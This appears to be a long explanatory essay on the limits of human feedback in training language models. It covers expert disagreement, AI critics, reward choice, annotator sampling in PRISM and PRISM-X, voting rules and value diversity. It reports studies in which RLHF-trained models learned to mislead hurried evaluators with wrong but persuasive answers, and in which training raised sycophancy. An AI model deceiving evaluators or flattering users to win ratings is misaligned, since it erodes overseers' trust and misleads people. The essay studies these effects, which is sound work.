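The programming result follows fairly directly from the design. The model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, so it learned to pass the kind of test that evaluators mostly wrote. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because a pilot study showed that evaluators check programs this way. The reward matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). It therefore imitated a hurried programmer fairly well, but the question-answering result is stronger evidence about RLHF because both of its rewards came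 from human judgements.

The three-minute time limit matters too. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators could only look for the relevant part. More time would probably have helped, though Wen and colleagues did not test this. They note that users who vote on public comparison sites often spend about a minute.

The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters each, and are now several generations old. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, which should reduce the harm, but the mistakes that remain are likely to be the ones people find hardest to notice.

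### Do experts solve it?

The obvious remedy is to hire people who know the subject, as NVIDIA did for the code and science in HelpSteer3-Preference. OpenAI went further for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work. Its tasks, such as producing engineering drawings and financial spreadsheets, came from 44 occupations and took a professional seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the results without being told who or what had produced them, and a single comparison took over an hour.

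Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, no more often than ordinary annotators in early RLHF projects, though the experts' tasks were much harder. The measure gives half credit when only one expert declares a tie, so random verdicts would score 50% if there were no ties and 56% if wins, losses and ties were equally common.

Physicians agree somewhat more often in HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, where they judge only whether a chatbot's answer meets a single written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, they would have agreed in about 65% of cases by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.37.

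Other researchers have measured agreement on related material. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench for Japan. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had scientists judge individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) had experts label the claims in an AI system's answers. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) had lawyers, law graduates and law students judge whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. Some of these papers use Krippendorff's alpha where there were more than two judges, and it can be read much like kappa.

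| Study | What experts judged | Agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better | 70.8% | Not reported |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether an answer meets a medical criterion | 77.5% | About 0.37 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | The same, in Japanese | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Whether a criticism is correct | 85.8% | 0.28 |
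| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Whether a criticism is significant | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* | Whether an answer states a claim | Not reported | 0.53 |
| *AIReg-Bench* | Legal compliance | Not reported | 0.65 |

The row with the highest agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A kappa of 0.28 alongside 85.8% agreement implies that the scientists called about 89% of the criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, they agreed on only about a fifth of the criticisms that at least one of them considered wrong. Experts readily agree about good work, but a developer training a model that rarely makes mistakes needs them to agree on which answers contain the mistakes.

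Low agreement can also hide real improvements. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated AI-written analyses before and after a change to the system. The change appeared to raise quality by 0.39 points, but the experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the user's question was ambiguous or left out information, compared with 13.4% when medicine had no settled answer and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Developers could therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller questions, but only slightly, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Choosing different physicians would not help much either, because differences in how strict they were accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. None of the physicians judged the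 same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining variation comes from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments.

Asking several experts helps if their mistakes are independent. Suppose every disagreement in *GDPval* was a mistake by one of the two experts. Each expert would then be right about 82% of the time, and the majority verdict of three would be right about 91% of the time. Getting three verdicts would take more than three hours of professional work per comparison. But if a polished answer misleads one expert, it will probably mislead the others too.

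Experts are therefore a partial solution, and they help less as models improve. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the least capable models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. In 2025 the best model they tested matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks, and models have improved since. Disagreement increases when two pieces of work are closer in quality. This does little harm if both are good, but it is a serious problem if one contains an error that only some experts can find, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. For work at the edge of a field, only a handful of people may be able to check it.

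### Showing the annotator a critique

Finding an error is usually harder than confirming one that somebody else has pointed out. Saunders and colleagues therefore trained a model to criticise summaries and showed annotators eight of its criticisms for each summary. With this help, annotators found 45% of the planted flaws, compared with 27% without it, in about the same time. The share of their criticisms that the summaries' writers considered valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without), so they were not simply accepting whatever the model suggested. They also found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

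Even with help, annotators missed more than half of the planted flaws. They were also listing flaws rather than choosing between two answers; Saunders and colleagues had tried a comparison task first but found it harder to work with. A critic model can also only help with flaws it can describe. Their models could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to explain why, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

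In 2024, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*. Wen and colleagues, surveying this kind of work, object that most researchers other than Saunders and colleagues have not tested their assistants on the subtle, misleading errors that RLHF tends to produce.

Later experiments have found that people start to copy the assistant. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make these workers faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. The model then scored much higher against these labels than against labels from people working alone. A developer who tests an AI critic against labels made with its help could easily conclude that it works even if it does not.

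Scepticism about AI seems to help people catch its mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI-written labels for tables of emissions data, and those who liked AI less were more accurate because they left fewer wrong labels uncorrected. The design of the review tool may also help. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers an AI judge's label but requires them to select one themselves instead of clicking to approve it.

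Copying can also make annotators look more reliable than they are. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped the four people see the paper clearly, or it may have anchored them to one opinion. Researchers can tell these apart by planting flaws, as Saunders and colleagues did, because a critique that only anchors people won't help them find more of the planted flaws.

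### Judging the steps

An annotator can judge a solution one step at a time instead of as a whole, which should help with some of the errors that Wen and colleagues describe. In one of their examples, the model argued from one claim to a second and from the second to a third. The last step was a fallacy, but evaluators found the whole argument reasonable. Someone who had to approve each step separately might have rejected that one. Rewarding clear steps would also discourage the tangled code that made the programs hard to check. Wen and colleagues asked only for a verdict on the whole answer, and they suggest testing finer-grained feedback.

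But small errors of judgement add up over a long solution. An annotator who wrongly rejects 2% of good steps would find fault with about a third of perfect 20-step solutions (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). A solution can also be wrong because it leaves out a step, even if every step it contains is right. For example, several participants in Perry and colleagues' study wrote code that checked whether a file's address started with the permitted folder. That line does what it was meant to do, but the code also needed a line to handle shortcuts that lead out of the folder.

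Judging every step also takes a lot of time, so developers are tempted to have a model check first. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset about AI agents that carry out long tasks, language models flagged suspected errors step by step, and people then judged whether each flag was right. To save effort, people reviewed only the runs in which a model had flagged something. They could catch false alarms, but they never saw a run whose errors all the models had missed. This favours precision (few false alarms) over recall (few missed errors), as the paper acknowledges, but recall matters more for answers that might mislead people.

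### Checking without judging

For some tasks, the developer can leave human judgement out of the reward. Wen and colleagues did this as a control, retraining their models with rewards for choosing the right option for a question or writing a program that passed every official test. Accuracy now rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted grew much less than with the original reward. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the original problem.

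Tests protect only against the errors they check for. The model that learned to mislead programmers was also rewarded for passing tests, but only two easy ones per problem, while the full set averaged 34. One participant in Perry and colleagues' study tested an AI-written function, found that it worked, and submitted it with a memory error and an overflow that the tests had not covered. Tests written by the people who would otherwise judge the code can miss the same errors those people would miss.

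A machine-checked proof is stronger than any set of tests. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so persuasive writing has no effect and nobody needs to follow the argument. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, which can be difficult, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. The same method can show that a program meets a formal specification, if someone can write down everything the program should do.

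Some answer keys also depend on human judgement. For the reading questions, three to five people had decided the right answers, with no time limit. Developers can pay for this on a few thousand questions, but not on every answer a model writes during training. Many of the questions developers use RLHF for have no answer key.

Rewarding correctness alone can also have drawbacks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a question-answering model only for choosing the right option, its explanations were generally unconvincing because they didn't affect the reward, and evaluators often answered that they weren't sure. Where a reliable test of correctness exists, a developer could first use it to discard the wrong answers, then ask annotators to compare the explanations for the right ones. Style could still sway the annotators, but they would no longer reward wrong answers for it.

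## PRISM: how the choice of annotators changes the result

No expert or test can settle which answer is better when a question is about abortion, religion or how to deal with a difficult parent, so the result depends on whom the developer asks. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded enough about the person making each judgement to study this effect. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research.

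Each person first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. Most (1,396) then talked to chatbots, usually in six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something that divides people in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the model they rated highest. The 8,011 conversations produced 68,371 scores. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidance on what makes an answer good, whereas NVIDIA had told its annotators what to value.

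### Who took part

Prolific offers samples matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity only in Britain and the United States. Kirk and colleagues aimed for 300 people in each country but ended up with 341 and 386, because cyberattacks interrupted some participants, who returned to finish after Prolific had replaced them. The samples differed from the census on combinations of the three traits, so the researchers selected a better-matched subset of 243 British and 230 American participants. Gaps of up to about seven percentage points remained. The British sample has too few people over 65, and the American one has too many white people and too few Hispanic people.

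For the rest of the world, they recruited country by country so that no region would dominate. The full sample is still some way from a cross-section of humanity:

| Trait | Share of the 1,500 |
|---|---|
| Lives in the US or Britain | 48% |
| White | 65% |
| University degree | 59% |
| Under 35 | 50% |
| 65 or older | 7% |
| Not religious | 51% |
| Muslim | 2% |
| Hindu | 0.3% |

The last row covers only five people. Some of the regional labels are also broader than the groups they describe, since 94% of the Middle Eastern participants were born in Israel and 91 of the 118 African participants were born in South Africa. All participants had to be fluent in English, and all were internet users who take part in paid studies.

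### Panels that choose for other people

The ideal experiment would train one model on feedback from a single group, such as men, and another on everyone's feedback, then ask people how much they liked each. Kirk and colleagues approximated this with the 21 existing models. They drew a panel of participants at random, used the panel's scores to choose its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited other people. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members drawn from a whole census-matched sample. Others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

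Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Panels drawn from one group tended to pick models that served people outside that group worse. In the American sample, panels of men chose worse for the population as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white Americans, by contrast, appeared to choose better for the American sample on average than representative panels did, but their choices left non-white people worse off.

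That sounds paradoxical, but it can easily happen when one group makes up most of the population. Suppose two models get these average scores:

| | White people (70%) | Everyone else (30%) | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 75 | 55 | 69 |
| Model Y | 70 | 65 | 68.5 |

A panel of 100 white people will usually detect X's five-point lead. In a mixed panel, X leads by only half a point, so Y will often win by chance. The white panel's choice therefore does slightly better on the overall average, but X scores ten points lower than Y with everyone else. A developer who checks only the average would conclude that the less representative panel was better.

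No model was most people's favourite. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared beside three other models, compared with 25% if participants had chosen at random. Its chance would be lower against all 20 rivals at once. Some of the remaining 55% is probably noise, because a model can occasionally give a poor answer and PRISM's participants sometimes gave the same answer very different scores. Even a model that suited everybody would therefore not win every time.

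The experiment can't show why the panels chose differently. Participants picked their own subjects, and the models' rankings depended on the subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies but not in free conversations, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. American participants asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. A group could therefore favour a model because of what its members talked about, even if they would have judged any given answer the same way as everyone else. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found clusters of nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, where people still disagreed about the answers.

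Some of the large regional differences in model rankings may be noise. Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and Meta's Llama model of the same size ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. Only 60 participants were born in Asia, and even random groups of 100 people produced noisy rankings of the top ten models.

### The arithmetic of a skewed pool

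A small calculation shows how an unrepresentative annotator pool can reverse a result. Suppose that 90% of group 1 prefers answer A to answer B, and 90% of group 2 prefers B to A. Group 1 makes up 55% of the population but only 40% of the annotators.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 55% | 45% | 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 54% |
| Annotators | 40% | 60% | 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 42% |

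In this example, 54% of the population prefers A, but most of the annotators prefer B. A's Bradley-Terry score should be ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16 higher than B's, but the reward model will score B higher by 0.32. Hiring more annotators from the same sources doesn't help. A random sample of 100 people from the population would show the right majority about 79% of the time, while 1,000 annotators from the skewed pool would almost never show it.

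If the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, it can easily correct the result by weighting each comparison by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the annotators. The weights are 0.55/0.40 = 1.375 for group 1 and 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 for group 2. The weighted share choosing A is then 0.40 × 1.375 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 54%, which matches the share in the population.

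Weighting makes the result somewhat noisier, because it relies more heavily on fewer people. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1 / (0.40 × 1.375² + 0.60 × 0.75²) = 0.914 of the original, so 1,000 weighted comparisons give about as much information as 914 unweighted ones. This 9% loss is small and worth accepting to get the right answer.

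Weighting shrinks the effective sample more steeply as a group gets rarer among the annotators. If group 1 supplied only 10 of 1,000 annotators, each of them would need a weight of 55, and the effective sample would shrink to about 33 people. If it supplied none, weighting could not represent it. Kirk and colleagues ran into both problems when they tried to match the census. A perfectly matched sample of 300 would have included 0.83 of a Black woman aged 18 to 24, and they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54.

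Weighting also can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded. Suppose the two groups are political camps and the developer knows only each annotator's sex. If group 1 is 40% of the men and 40% of the women in the pool, any weights based on sex leave the result at 42%. The census matching in PRISM covered age, sex and ethnicity but not politics, education or income. Kirk and colleagues warn that trimming a sample to match the first three can make it less representative on the others, because fewer people remain.

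Even weighting by a recorded trait such as age may mislead, because a 70-year-old who does online studies for pay may not share the tastes of most 70-year-olds, and a large weight would magnify the difference. Finally, a developer has to choose whether the weights should match the citizens of one country, the current users of a product or everyone the product might affect, and each choice could produce a different winner.

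### Why a perfect sample can still give a strange winner

Even with exactly the right sample of annotators, the developer still has to combine their comparisons into one ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the rule with five people choosing a colour:

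| | Two people | Three people | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | First | Second | 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 |
| Blue | Third | First | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Green | Second | Third | 2 × 1 = 2 |

Red wins even though three of the five like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red three votes to two. A developer can therefore change the winner by adding a candidate response that nobody ranks first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that near-copies of an existing answer can have the same effect.

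Annotators could also manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. In the example, if the three who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, red would fall to four points and blue would win with six.

Red is still a defensible winner, because nobody ranks it last, whereas two people rank blue last. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each person's own ranking, so someone who loathes an answer can't lower its score more than someone who likes every other answer slightly better. They point out that this limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, but also gives too little weight to a minority with a pressing need.

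Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer a rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns probabilities to the answers so that no other assignment would beat them on average in head-to-head votes. An answer that wins a majority against every rival gets 100% probability. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by majority, the model varies its answers instead of settling on one arbitrarily. They show that Nash learning from human feedback, an existing family of training methods, comes close to this rule using ordinary comparisons.

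*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) supports the alternative on different grounds. It compares the average benefit people get with the highest average possible. When people's choices respond sharply to differences in benefit, standard RLHF can guarantee at most about half the share of that maximum that the Nash method can. These guarantees describe worst cases, which may be rare in real data. In the colour example, maximal lotteries would choose blue every time, which gives two people in five their last choice. The rule is better for majorities, but it does little to help a developer who is worried about minorities.

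Better sampling doesn't solve that problem either. In the college chatbot example, the customers came disproportionately from well-off families. If low-income students were 20% of the customers but 35% of all students, weighting would raise the share who want to hear about the Pell Grant to 35%, but the chatbot would still learn to leave it out.

### Two years later, the same people

If no single model suits most people, a developer could train one to adapt to each of them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this by bringing back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, in September 2025. They started from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, which Meta had already tuned on its own preference data, and compared four treatments:

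- the model as Meta released it
- the model after further training on all the PRISM participants' preferences together
- the same training plus a short code for each participant, learned from that person's own scores
- no further training, but a written description of the participant in the model's instructions (half of these participants got a larger Llama model)

Participants did not know which model was which. They wrote an opening message, picked their favourite of the four models' answers, then talked to all four for at least two minutes and rated the conversations. They did this four times, once for each kind of conversation in PRISM and once about their emotional wellbeing.

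| Model | Picked first | Odds compared with Meta's version | Rating compared with Meta's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's version | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 |
| Trained with individual codes | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 |

Pooled training accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the total gain, depending on the column. The individual codes added 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. When participants ranked the models after talking to them, the difference between the two trained models was not statistically clear. Writing a description of the user into the instructions gave worse results than doing nothing, although Kirk and colleagues expect that to work better with stronger models.

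There are several possible reasons why tailoring helped so little. People may share most of their tastes. Each participant had also supplied only about 49 scores on average, which is little data for learning one person's preferences. Inconsistency in people's own judgements also limits how well a model can predict them, and the conversation a participant rated highest was the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason: returning participants may have raised the same subjects as before, so the pooled model had already learned what they liked to hear about those subjects.

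We can't conclude from this experiment that diverse annotators make a better model, because Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on the same amount of feedback from a narrow group. The gain may have come from extra training on this kind of conversation, regardless of who supplied the scores. The judges had also helped to train the models, so nobody knows whether other people would have liked the models as much.

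### Longer answers

Training also made the answers longer, which explains part of the gain. Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied the odds that a participant would pick it by 1.57. The models trained on PRISM wrote 49 more characters than Meta's version on average. As a rough estimate, that difference alone would multiply the odds by 1.57 to the power of 0.49, or 1.25.

| Model | Average opening answer | Odds expected from length | Actual odds |
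|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's version | 306 characters | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 355 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Trained with individual codes | 355 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| Given a written description | 262 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Length could explain nearly all the penalty for written descriptions and most of the benefit of pooled training. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted statistically for length, the advantage of pooled training shrank sharply, but the model with individual codes kept a clear lead over Meta's version. Tailoring may therefore matter more than it appears to in the first table.

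The models probably learned to write at length from PRISM itself. PRISM instructed its 21 models to stay under 50 words, partly to keep length from affecting the scores. Most exceeded this limit, with an average of 89 words, and participants scored longer answers higher.

Still, preferring longer answers is not always a mistake. A 306-character answer is only about 50 words, and another 17 words may well add something useful. The figure of 1.57 can't hold for much longer answers, since an extra 1,000 characters would then multiply the odds by about 90.

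### Rewarded flattery

Kirk and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.4, score the chatbots' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. They then estimated how much each trait raised participants' ratings, holding length and the other traits constant. The last column below gives the product of the two estimates.

| Trait | Change after training on PRISM | Rating points per point of the trait | Approximate contribution |
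|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, concrete advice | +0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Acting like a friend | +0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Taking clear positions | −0.11 | No clear effect | 0 |

The two trained models scored about seven points higher on average than the two untrained ones, so flattery may account for roughly a sixth of the difference. Specific advice accounts for about twice as much. These are correlations, however, and they depend on how GPT-5.4 rated flattery. The researchers checked that it gave similar scores when it graded the same conversations again, but this doesn't show that the scores were accurate.

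Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer an agreeable falsehood when the truth is hard to recognise. In PRISM-X, people chatted about subjects they chose, and nobody had written the answers to deceive them. They still gave higher scores to mild flattery, and the model trained on those scores produced more of it. This result is perhaps more worrying because the setting was more ordinary. A conversation of a few minutes can't show whether people would still want the flattery after a year. Kirk and colleagues warn that such friendliness could foster long-term dependence, though they did not measure that.

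### Can better sampling cure bias?

Casper and colleagues classed unrepresentative annotators and annotators with harmful biases as tractable problems, both to be addressed by better selection and training. The PRISM experiments suggest that selection can help only with biases that differ between groups, because changing the mix of people then changes the result. If 60% of every group picks the more flattering of two answers, the pool will pick it 60% of the time however the groups are mixed or weighted, even if the sample is perfectly representative.

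PRISM's participants were far more varied than OpenAI's 40 contractors or Anthropic's 28 select workers, but the model trained on their preferences still became more verbose and sycophantic. Developers have to deal with such shared biases in other ways, for example by instructing annotators to prefer the shorter of two equally good answers, as NVIDIA did, or by adjusting for length when they fit the reward model. Both methods override what the annotators would otherwise have chosen, so a developer who wants to follow a representative public while correcting its biases has to decide which preferences to correct.

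### Training on one group at a time

Of the studies discussed so far, the one by Ali and colleagues comes closest to directly testing how much models change when only the annotators' group changes. Besides comparing ways to handle disagreement, they trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. The two groups in each pair contributed equal numbers of ratings, and they repeated the training on seven base models.

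Men rated the chatbot's answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did. The models trained on these ratings differed only slightly. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences between models were statistically clear.

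Other decisions about the same toxicity ratings mattered more:

| Choice in training | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 |
| Five-point ratings instead of agree or disagree | −0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | −0.084 |
| Training on all the ratings instead of no training | −0.242 |

The study probably overstates how much demographic groups matter for ordinary chatbot training. All the prompts concerned gender, a divisive subject, and Ali and colleagues focused on the traits where the groups' ratings had already differed.

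People within each group also disagreed widely, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups. An annotator's sex or politics is therefore a poor predictor of how they will rate a particular answer. A developer who fills quotas by sex, politics and ethnicity will capture only a small part of the variation in people's judgements, which is a reason to record each person's choices as well as their traits.

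The two groups in a pair differ in more than who the annotators were. Each person rated only five answers, and each answer had about three raters, so the groups can't have rated exactly the same material. A more serious problem is that Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models, although they first checked that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. When it gives models trained on white or liberal participants' ratings a higher score for emotional awareness, those models may be better, or its scores may simply match those participants' idea of emotional awareness. Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than white participants did, so the groups may well mean different things by the term. To test this, members of both groups would need to rate both models without knowing which is which, to see whether each group prefers the model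 trained on its own feedback.

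## Community Alignment: preferences that the options on offer cannot show

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) explains a problem that better sampling of annotators can't solve, using the example of people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One person wants an answer about the comfort of faith, while another would rather hear that healing takes time. If the developer's model almost always writes the secular reply, annotators will almost never see the religious one. Their choices will then show which secular wording they like, but not whether they wanted a religious reply, even if the pool of annotators matches the census perfectly.

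Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, put this as a difference between the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the answers vary, and the preferences annotators express by choosing. PRISM's participants varied a good deal, and its answers came from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argue that the answers nevertheless varied too little, and built a dataset called Community Alignment in response. (This is Lily Zhang. A different Zhang led *Diverging Preferences*.)

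### Two dimensions of values

To measure variety in values, the researchers borrowed two dimensions from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel:

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional or secular-rational | Religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride | Reason, individual autonomy, acceptance of social change |
| Survival or self-expression | Economic and physical security, low trust and tolerance | Tolerance, environmental protection, a say in decisions |

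The dimensions come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics like God, abortion and national pride. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains that Inglehart and Welzel applied factor analysis to national-level figures. This method replaces answers that rise and fall together with a few underlying scores.

### What 15,000 people chose

In an initial trial, about 200 people in each of five countries judged sample answers and wrote the replies they would have liked. The two dimensions distinguished people's preferences better than views on gender roles or individualism did, so they made up 70% of the main survey. For that survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the population on age, sex, education and region, and the American sample also matched it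 on race.

The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of them, each with four answers from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers had picked three of the answers by hand, one for each end of a dimension and one balanced. The fourth was the model's ordinary reply. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of these values.

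Scores were distributed similarly in all five countries, centred near 0.5 with a wide spread on both sides. This is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel derived these dimensions from differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that countries differ less on everyday requests than on questions about God or abortion. Recruiting in more countries may therefore add less variety on these dimensions than a developer would expect.

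The scores leave out every case where someone chose the ordinary reply. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, so the American scores rest on a minority of Americans' choices. The researchers excluded these cases because the ordinary reply usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values, which gave people with those values two suitable options and everyone else one.

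It also leaves very few choices per person. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the researchers divided them evenly. Without the ordinary replies, a typical American's score on a dimension is an average of about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the three remaining answers would have a 37% chance of scoring below 0.5 and the same chance of scoring above it. The scores of many such people would also centre on 0.5 and spread widely on both sides, so the spread alone doesn't prove that people's values differ. A better test would be whether people who tend to choose the traditional answer in one half of the prompts also tend to choose it in the other half.

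### Twenty-one models, one outlook

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on. On the hand-picked answers, it agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models leaned secular-rational and self-expressive. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When the researchers asked a small Llama model to introduce a paper about Wikipedia, its English version mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi version mentioned free access and saving time.

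The paper reports that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions, not how often people liked the models' answers. It is also affected by the small number of choices each person made. If the lowest model scores had been 0.5, people choosing at random three times per dimension would have produced a figure of 40%.

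The evidence about the models is firmer, because each model answered every prompt 20 times. Annotators usually see at most four answers, so the researchers checked what sets of four contained. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival one. The paper's text gives the share of sets lacking one or the other as 60–80%, but these averages imply 85% and 70%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not reliably help, since different words can express the same values. When a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o cheerfully agreed in all four replies and asked what was on the user's mind.

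### Asking for four answers at once

The usual way to produce candidate responses is to run the model four separate times. If a traditional answer turns up 4% of the time, the chance that at least one of the four responses is traditional is 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%. Raising that chance to 60% would take about 23 responses, far more than an annotator would read.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes a similar one less likely. It takes three steps:

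1. The developer gives one model the user's prompt and tells it to write four answers that represent diverse values, with a marker before each. The instruction doesn't name any values.
2. The model writes all four in a single reply. By the time it starts the second answer, the first is already in front of it, so it is less likely to repeat the same outlook.
3. A program splits the reply at the markers, and the annotator sees four separate answers.

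With this method, GPT-4o told the procrastinator in one reply that a break might be just what they needed, and in another suggested spending five minutes on the task. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, also found that asking for several answers in one pass gave more variety than separate runs, at comparable quality, though they measured variety in wording and in steps of computation, not in values.

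### Does the variety teach a model anything?

To find out, the researchers took opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and prepared three sets of answers: one from separate runs of Llama, PRISM's original set from 21 models, and one from Llama with the new method. For each of the four values, GPT-4o picked the answer in each group that expressed it best. The researchers trained two sizes of Llama on these choices, then asked GPT-4o whether the trained model's answers expressed the value more than the original model's did. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference on this measure. The table gives the range of win rates across three training methods and both model sizes.

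| Value | Separate runs of Llama | PRISM's 21 models | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

The paper summarises this as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%. That is about right for traditional and survival values but overstates the gain for secular-rational ones, perhaps because the models already favoured those values and had less room to improve. Training on PRISM's original answers also helped somewhat with survival values. A cheaper method, which only puts ten chosen answers in the model's instructions, produced smaller gains. In one case, this method made the small model worse at matching survival values with the new answers than with PRISM's (43% against 49%).

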